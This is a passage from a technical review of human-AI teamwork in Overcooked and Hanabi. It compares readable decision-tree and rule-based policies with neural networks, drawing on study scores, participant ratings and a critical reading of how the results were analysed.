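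In Forced Coordination, editing the tree brought no significant gain. The editing group's average score fell after the first round and then rose again. Paleja and colleagues compare this with human teams, which often get worse before they settle into a way of working. A simpler explanation is that the starting tree was already fairly good, so a careless change was more likely to harm it. Several people in this group still did better in the third and fourth rounds than anyone who played with the network, so a small tree did not prevent people who edited it well from scoring high.

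Skill with decision trees seems to have helped. In Optional Collaboration, people who knew them well improved more over the rounds (p < 0.01) and scored higher in the last round. Ratings of the editing interface averaged 58 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 28; some people rated it above 75 and others below 35. Most participants were engineering students, so the general public might gain less from editing.

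Editing the tree may also improve the person's own play, since they spend ten minutes thinking about the kitchen as they decide what their partner should do. A group that planned the partner's strategy in the same interface, but then played with the original tree, would show how much of the gain came from this thinking.

#### Improvement over the rounds

In Optional Collaboration, scores rose significantly from the first round to the last with the editable tree and the retrained tree (p < 0.01 for both), but not with the three partners that stayed the same. In Forced Coordination, no group improved significantly.

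Paleja and colleagues point out that the two groups that improved both had a policy that changed and that people could read. It is unclear from the study which of these mattered, because no group had a network that changed. The retraining method needs only recordings of the person's play, so it could be applied to a network too. If a group with a retrained network improved as much, readability would have contributed nothing to the improvement in the group whose readable policy was retrained.

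The other group's improvement depends on readability, since nobody can repair a network by editing its parameters by hand. But the comparison is still between a tree that went through three rounds of repairs and a network that had none.

#### Seeing the tree without changing it

People who could see the unchanging tree did not score significantly higher in either kitchen than people who couldn't.

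These trees may have been too simple for people to benefit much from seeing them. After a round of play, someone could work out most of what a tree with one or two tests does just by watching it. They could not predict the next random draw, even when they could see the tree. People might have learned more from seeing a tree of depth four with fixed actions.

A comparison between two groups of ten can also miss a moderate effect. It has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, and more after correcting for several comparisons.

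#### What people thought of their partners

People also rated how smoothly they worked with the partner, how much they trusted it, how much it contributed and how positively they saw it. In Forced Coordination, the ratings did not differ significantly between partners. In Optional Collaboration, they did:

- **Smooth teamwork.** People rated the editable tree above the retrained and hidden trees (p < 0.01), and the network above the hidden tree (p < 0.05).
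- **Trust and contribution.** The network rated above the retrained and hidden trees (p < 0.05).
- **Positive impression.** Both the editable tree and the network rated above the retrained and hidden trees.

Ratings mostly followed scores. People did not rate the network significantly higher than the editable tree on any measure, but the two partners' scores in this kitchen did not differ significantly either, so the ratings don't show that people will accept a weaker partner because they can edit it. People could see the retrained tree and its scores improved, but they liked it less than the partner they could edit themselves. Controlling the changes may matter more to people than knowing about them.

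### Equal scores and unequal preferences in Hanabi

The network scored higher in the kitchen study, so the results can't show which kind of partner people would prefer if both played equally well. Research using the card game Hanabi comes closer to that comparison.

In Hanabi, two players try to build five piles of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each player sees the other's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint, which points out all of the other player's cards of one colour or number. Three wrongly played cards end the game. The team's score is the number of cards in the piles, up to 25. Hints are limited, so good players infer more from a hint than its literal meaning, which works only if both players share the same conventions.

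*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) collects published scores for two-player games. The table shows some of them, with a dash where the paper lists no score.

| Agent | Kind | With a copy of itself | With unfamiliar programs | With people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piers | Hand-written rules | 17.3 | 11.2 | – |
| Intentional AI | Hand-written rules | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |
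| SmartBot | Hand-written rules | 23.0 | – | – |
| SAD | Network | 24.0 | 3.0 | – |
| SAD+AUX | Network | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | Network | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

The scores come from different studies with different partners, so small differences mean little, but some differences are large. Three networks score about 24 with copies of themselves, but two of them score 3.0 with unfamiliar programs and 9.2 with people. Intentional AI, whose rules are based on a model of what a human player would infer from a hint, has the lowest score of the six with a copy of itself but scores 15.0 with people.

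For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports an average score of 17 for pairs of people on a Hanabi website. Online averages may be unreliable because players often abandon a game once a perfect score is no longer possible, as *The Hanabi Challenge* notes.

#### SmartBot against Other-Play

Siu and colleagues had 29 people play with two agents: SmartBot, the rule-based agent with the highest score when paired with a copy of itself, and Other-Play, a neural network. Other-Play's training method is designed for zero-shot coordination, which means playing well with partners not seen in training, and to keep the agent from developing private conventions. Each person played three games with one agent and then three with the other, without knowing which was which. The order varied between people.

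The scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = 0.709). This doesn't prove that the agents were equally good partners, because Hanabi scores vary a lot with the order of the deck, and Siu and colleagues did not control the decks or report the average scores. But any performance gap was too small for this study to detect.

When people compared the two agents directly, they clearly preferred SmartBot to Other-Play. They trusted SmartBot more, understood it better, felt better understood by it, and considered it the better and more reliable player. Mental effort was the only question without a clear preference, and comments suggest that some people found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up on working with it. One person complained that Other-Play threw away cards after receiving hints about them.

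The dislike of Other-Play came mainly from experienced players. The 19 people who rated themselves as experienced scored it much lower than the other ten did on questions about teamwork, comfort and understanding, usually by more than one standard deviation. The two groups rated SmartBot about the same.

Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which doesn't work with an unpredictable partner. As evidence, they report that experience correlated significantly with score in SmartBot's games ($r = 0.247$) but not in Other-Play's ($r = 0.188$), but these two correlations are nearly the same size. The p-value of 0.0023 printed for SmartBot also looks like a mistake, because a correlation of 0.247 in about 85 games gives a p-value of about 0.02. The ratings support this explanation much better than the scores do.

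#### Readable rules and predictable behaviour

Participants in the Hanabi study never saw SmartBot's rules but still understood it better than Other-Play from its play alone, so they valued predictable behaviour rather than a policy they could read. SmartBot uses common human conventions, according to *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), a follow-up that tested it with people again. Other-Play was trained to play with partners trained the same way. Some agents of its kind use a colour hint to tell their partner to discard their fifth card, which a person would be unlikely to guess.

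A policy can be readable without being predictable, or the other way round. The cooking trees in the study by Paleja and colleagues had one or two tests, but because their leaves were random, even someone reading the tree couldn't be sure of the next action. A network that had learned human conventions could be easy to anticipate although nobody could follow its calculations. The Hanabi result therefore supports conventions that people share, and supports trees only indirectly. An expert in the game also wrote the rules behind that result, and there is no particular reason to expect a tree trained on reward to learn human conventions.

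The two studies agree more than they appear to. In the kitchen, people rated the network higher than the hidden tree, but the network was also the stronger partner. In Hanabi, where scores did not measurably differ, people preferred the agent whose behaviour they could understand. *In Pursuit Of Predictive Models Of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, the follow-up with 241 participants, found that certain measures of the agent's behaviour predicted people's preferences better than the team's final score did. These included how varied the agent's actions were and how well it played with other programs. Researchers can calculate both without human players, so they could test a tree and a network on these measures before asking people to play with either.

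## Trees written by language models and tested with unfamiliar partners

A language model can write a readable policy without copying a network or following gradients. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) do this for Overcooked-AI with a method called Co-π-tree. They test the trees on zero-shot coordination, which means playing with unfamiliar partners. On average, the trees outscored every network in the comparison, which appears to reverse the usual performance gap.

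### How Co-π-tree writes and revises a policy

Each policy consists of two trees. One predicts the partner's next action from what the partner is holding, what it last did and the state of the pots. The other chooses the agent's own action and can use that prediction. For example, if a soup is ready and the first tree predicts that the partner will serve it, the agent can start fetching onions for the next pot. Both trees output one of six macro-actions, such as "pick up a dish" and "put an onion in a pot".

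The language model GPT-4o writes and revises the trees over ten rounds:

1. **Plan.** The model receives the rules of the game, the legal actions and a few worked examples, and writes both trees in words.
2. **Code.** It turns the trees into a Python function made of if/elif branches. If the code crashes, the model sees the error message and tries again.
3. **Play.** The function plays with a training partner. A fixed program, the executor, finds a route for each macro-action and logs each scene in words.
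4. **Keep or discard.** The new trees replace the old ones if they score at least as well.
5. **Diagnose.** The model reads the log, names the branch that wasted the most time and describes how it should change. The next round starts from this diagnosis.

Changing one branch at a time helps because the team's score doesn't show which decision caused a failure. If several rounds bring no improvement, the method makes the model's writing more varied by raising its sampling temperature:

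$$\vartheta = \min\big(1.2,\ 0.4\,(1 + \ln(1 + u))\big)$$

Here $u$ is the number of rounds since the last improvement. The temperature starts at 0.4, rises to 0.68 after one unsuccessful round and reaches its cap after seven.

The finished trees run without the language model. They chose actions with 97.1% less delay than ProAgent and CausalPlan, two agents that consult a language model during play.

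### From a failure to a changed branch

The repaired tree from the first section, which gained about 27 points (a little over one soup), played in a small kitchen called Cramped Room. Zhang and colleagues print the full tree before and after the repairs.

The model traced the premature trips for dishes to a rule for when the agent's hands are empty:

```
if a soup is ready: fetch a dish
```

The model proposed a replacement, which later versions of the tree adopted:

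```
if a soup is ready:
    if a pot still needs onions: fetch an onion
    otherwise: fetch a dish
```

It also changed what the agent does when it is holding a dish and no soup is ready. The agent now puts the dish down if a pot is cooking and picks up an onion if all the pots are idle. A third change made the other tree predict that an empty-handed partner will fetch a dish when a soup is ready and no pot needs onions.

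Because the rules are in plain words, a reader can check these repairs, and two of them look wrong. Cramped Room has only one pot, and a pot full of finished soup can't take more onions, so the new rule about fetching onions while a soup is ready should never apply there. The higher score probably came from the other changes or from chance. The rule for an agent holding a dish also includes picking up an onion, which is impossible with full hands. The diagnosis instructions give this exact mistake as an example of what to avoid.

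#### The size of the final tree

The revised policy has about ten outcomes for predicting the partner and about two dozen for choosing the agent's action. That is more than the 16 leaves of a full tree of depth four, but many are redundant. One rule covers every situation in which the agent's hands are empty, and nine later rules cover the same situations.

Some of these rules conflict. When a soup is ready, every pot is full and the tree's previous prediction was that the partner would fetch a dish, an early rule sends the agent for an onion and a later one sends it for a dish. If the rules form a chain of if/elif branches, only the earlier one runs. The agent's action would then have only ten reachable outcomes, and the rules that use the current prediction of the partner's action would never run. The working policy may therefore be simpler than the printed one, but a reader has to know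 the order of the rules to see that.

### Scores with unfamiliar networks

The main test covers five kitchens, with 400 steps per episode and 20 points per soup. Six networks serve both as competitors and as partners:

- **Self-play** trained with a copy of itself.
- **PBT** (population-based training) trained within a group of networks.
- **FCP** (fictitious co-play) trained with networks saved at different stages of learning.
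- **MEP** (maximum-entropy population-based training) trained with a group that was rewarded for varied behaviour.
- **COLE**, from *Cooperative Open-ended Learning Framework for Zero-shot Coordination* (2023), concentrated on partners it worked with badly.
- **The imitator** copied recordings of human play.

Each network played with the other five. For the trees, Zhang and colleagues used one of the six networks as the training partner and tested with the other five, then repeated this with each network as the training partner. The table shows average team rewards for both player positions, and the last row gives the average of each column.

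| Kitchen and position | Self-play | PBT | FCP | MEP | COLE | Imitator | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room, Player 0 | 155.0 | 161.3 | 175.8 | 161.3 | 153.8 | 131.3 | 182.3 |
| Cramped Room, Player 1 | 157.5 | 158.8 | 170.3 | 168.8 | 153.8 | 130.0 | 180.1 |
| Coordination Ring, Player 0 | 103.8 | 118.8 | 136.3 | 152.0 | 150.3 | 96.3 | 165.9 |
| Coordination Ring, Player 1 | 127.5 | 127.5 | 137.5 | 140.0 | 144.0 | 96.3 | 162.1 |
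| Counter Circuit, Player 0 | 30.0 | 43.8 | 42.5 | 53.8 | 85.0 | 47.5 | 117.8 |
| Counter Circuit, Player 1 | 36.3 | 35.0 | 37.5 | 65.0 | 86.3 | 40.0 | 116.0 |
| Asymmetric Advantages, Player 0 | 151.3 | 147.5 | 141.3 | 116.3 | 187.5 | 150.0 | 274.6 |
| Asymmetric Advantages, Player 1 | 190.0 | 136.3 | 170.0 | 177.5 | 150.0 | 82.5 | 239.1 |
| Forced Coordination, Player 0 | 12.5 | 21.3 | 56.3 | 23.8 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 62.7 |
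| Forced Coordination, Player 1 | 28.8 | 61.3 | 18.8 | 35.0 | 41.3 | 21.3 | 35.6 |
| **Average** | 99.3 | 101.2 | 108.6 | 109.4 | 119.2 | 83.5 | 153.6 |

The trees averaged about 154, compared with 119 for COLE, the best network, and 109 for FCP. They beat COLE by 29%, or nearly two soups per episode. Zhang and colleagues report a 35.4% improvement, but this is over the average of all their baselines, including the weak imitator. Two other baselines, ProAgent and CausalPlan, averaged 142 and 144, so the trees were only 6% better than the best baseline overall.

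About half of the trees' lead over COLE comes from the Asymmetric Advantages layout, where each cook has easier access to different parts of the kitchen. In Cramped Room, the trees beat the best network by less than half a soup.

The choice of partners also slightly favours the trees if COLE is a better partner than the other networks. The trees played some of their test games with COLE, but COLE never played with a copy of itself.

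#### The exception in Forced Coordination

In Forced Coordination, the kitchen with the barrier, the tree scored 35.6 as Player 1, below PBT at 61.3 and COLE at 41.3.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the tree had adapted to its training partner's habits, such as when that partner leaves an onion on the counter. The unrevised tree's results fit this explanation. It scored 66.8 as Player 0 and 35.8 as Player 1, so revising it with a training partner did not help in this kitchen. PBT's advantage is also uncertain, because its score had a standard deviation of 42 and it scored only 21.3 as Player 0.

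### What the revisions and predictions contribute

Zhang and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. The averages below cover the same ten rows as before.

| Version | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Full method | 153.6 |
| Predicts the partner while writing the tree, but doesn't use the prediction during play | 155.0 |
| No prediction of the partner | 145.1 |
| First draft, with no revisions | 142.1 |
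| COLE, for comparison | 119.2 |

The first draft already had two-thirds of the full method's lead over COLE, so most of that lead comes from what the method starts with: the language model's knowledge, the instructions and examples, the simplified inputs and the executor.

Using the prediction during play made no clear difference to the average score, and the version that didn't use it scored higher in six of the ten rows. Even the trees with no prediction beat COLE by about 26 points. The trees' advantage over the networks therefore did not come mainly from reasoning about the partner.

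### Results with people

Zhang and colleagues recruited 20 volunteers aged 18 to 30, nearly all of them new to Overcooked. After at least five practice rounds, each person played two episodes with each version of the tree, one in each position. The order of the versions was random.

The full method had the highest average reward in all five kitchens. The version that didn't use its predictions during play came next, followed by the version with no predictions. Predictions may help more with people than with networks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the networks' actions were harder to predict.

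These results compare only versions of the tree, so they don't show whether the trees would beat networks when playing with people. In the kitchen study by Paleja and colleagues, the network usually did better. Zhang and colleagues also don't say how many volunteers played in each kitchen.

### Why networks fail with strangers

A network can play well with its training partner and badly with a stranger simply because the stranger leads it into unfamiliar situations. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, each of which can light one of two numbered bulbs. Whether the number is odd or even tells Bob which animal she saw. This rule works with any partner, but if Alice always pressed the same button in training, Bob has learned only what that button's bulbs mean. He then fails when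 a new partner presses another button, even though the bulb gives him all the information he needs.

In the kitchen task, when a person leaves plates on several counters, some published networks stand in a corner or keep picking up and putting down the same onion, even though they can perform every step needed to make soup.

Gessler and colleagues measured how much of the problem comes from unfamiliar situations. They trained ten networks separately by self-play and paired them with each other. They trained ten more, also by self-play, but started their practice episodes from situations that had come up when different networks played together.

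| Kitchen | Ordinary training, with itself | Ordinary training, with strangers | Varied starts, with itself | Varied starts, with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Training with varied starts raised the average with strangers from 166 to 212. Some of this gain may be specific to the experiment, because the starting situations came from the same ten networks later used as test partners. But the gain shows that much of the loss with strangers comes from a lack of varied experience, and that networks can recover this loss. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original Overcooked game is a poor test of coordination with strangers.

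In *PopGen* (2026), a language model writes readable programs that play in many different styles, and an agent trains with them as partners. In four environments, agents trained this way earned higher rewards with new partners than agents trained with neural networks meant to play in the same styles.

### An eight-rule program

*KnowPC* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also beats neural networks with a readable policy, but without a language model. The policy is a list of if-then rules built from 13 conditions and nine macro-actions. With just 12 of the conditions, eight of the actions and up to four conditions per rule, there are about $1.6 \times 10^{39}$ possible eight-rule programs, far too many to search without guidance.

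To narrow the search, the method first learns the rules of the game from recorded play, for example that a cook needs empty hands to take an onion. It then reasons one step ahead. An onion is useful only if it can go into a pot, so the rule for fetching one should also require a pot with space. A genetic algorithm then combines rules that meet these requirements and keeps the programs that score best. Without the reasoning, the search scored 0 in every kitchen.

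Gu and colleagues print the program for Counter Circuit, which has eight rules and takes a random action when none of them applies. Under one rule, the cook fetches an onion if its hands are empty, a pot needs onions and no soup is ready. The rules respond only to the partner's effects on the kitchen, such as an onion on the counter, and never check what the partner is holding or doing.

Even so, the programs did better on average with unfamiliar partners than networks trained with self-play, PBT, FCP, MEP, COLE or E3T, a newer method that mixes random actions into the training partner's play. When paired with imitations of human players, the programs clearly beat the networks in Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination but scored slightly below the best network in Cramped Room and Coordination Ring.

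The programs also did better when Gu and colleagues moved some of the equipment in each kitchen without retraining any policy. This is partly because the path-finding software works out a new route while the program's rules stay the same. A network trained in one kitchen has to navigate the new layout without that software. A stronger comparison would use a network trained in many kitchens, like the randomly generated ones in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025).

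### Has the gap reversed?

The readable policies beat these particular networks, but they had a great deal of help. The table compares what each kind of policy receives.

| | Co-π-tree | Gu and colleagues' program | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge before training | Game rules, legal actions and worked examples | A hand-made list of conditions and macro-actions | No written rules |
| Input | What both cooks hold, the state of the pots and recent actions | What the cook holds and which equipment it can use | The whole kitchen grid, including positions |
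| Output | Six macro-actions | Nine macro-actions | Single moves and "interact" |
| Reward in training | Finished soups | Finished soups | Finished soups, often with extra rewards for steps such as filling a pot |

The networks receive more information, but they have to learn for themselves how to navigate and what each object means. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), which introduced this version of the game, gives them six basic actions: moving in four directions, standing still, and interacting with whatever is in front of them.

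The tree's simpler input may matter most with unfamiliar partners. If a partner takes an unusual route, a network's input changes, possibly to one that did not occur in training. The tree's input contains no positions, so it changes only when someone picks up or puts down an object or the state of a pot changes. This input and the macro-actions remove much of the difficulty of playing with unfamiliar partners, and a network that used both would benefit too. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Gu and colleagues tested such a network.

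The networks could also have been stronger. In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, the self-play networks that Zhang and colleagues tested scored 151.3 and 190.0 with unfamiliar partners, while those of Gessler and colleagues scored 278. The partners in the second study had all learned by the same method, which probably made them easier to play with, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But half of the tree's lead over COLE comes from this kitchen, and better networks might shrink that lead considerably.

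The earlier formula for the measured gap, $D = C - e + t$, shows what the reversal means. For COLE and the tree, $D$ is about −34. The cost of legibility, $C$, and the tree's training shortfall, $t$, can't be negative, so

$$e = C + t + 34 \ge 34$$

COLE therefore fell at least 34 points short of the best possible policy for these partners. The result puts no upper limit on $C$, so a well-trained network could still beat the best readable tree.
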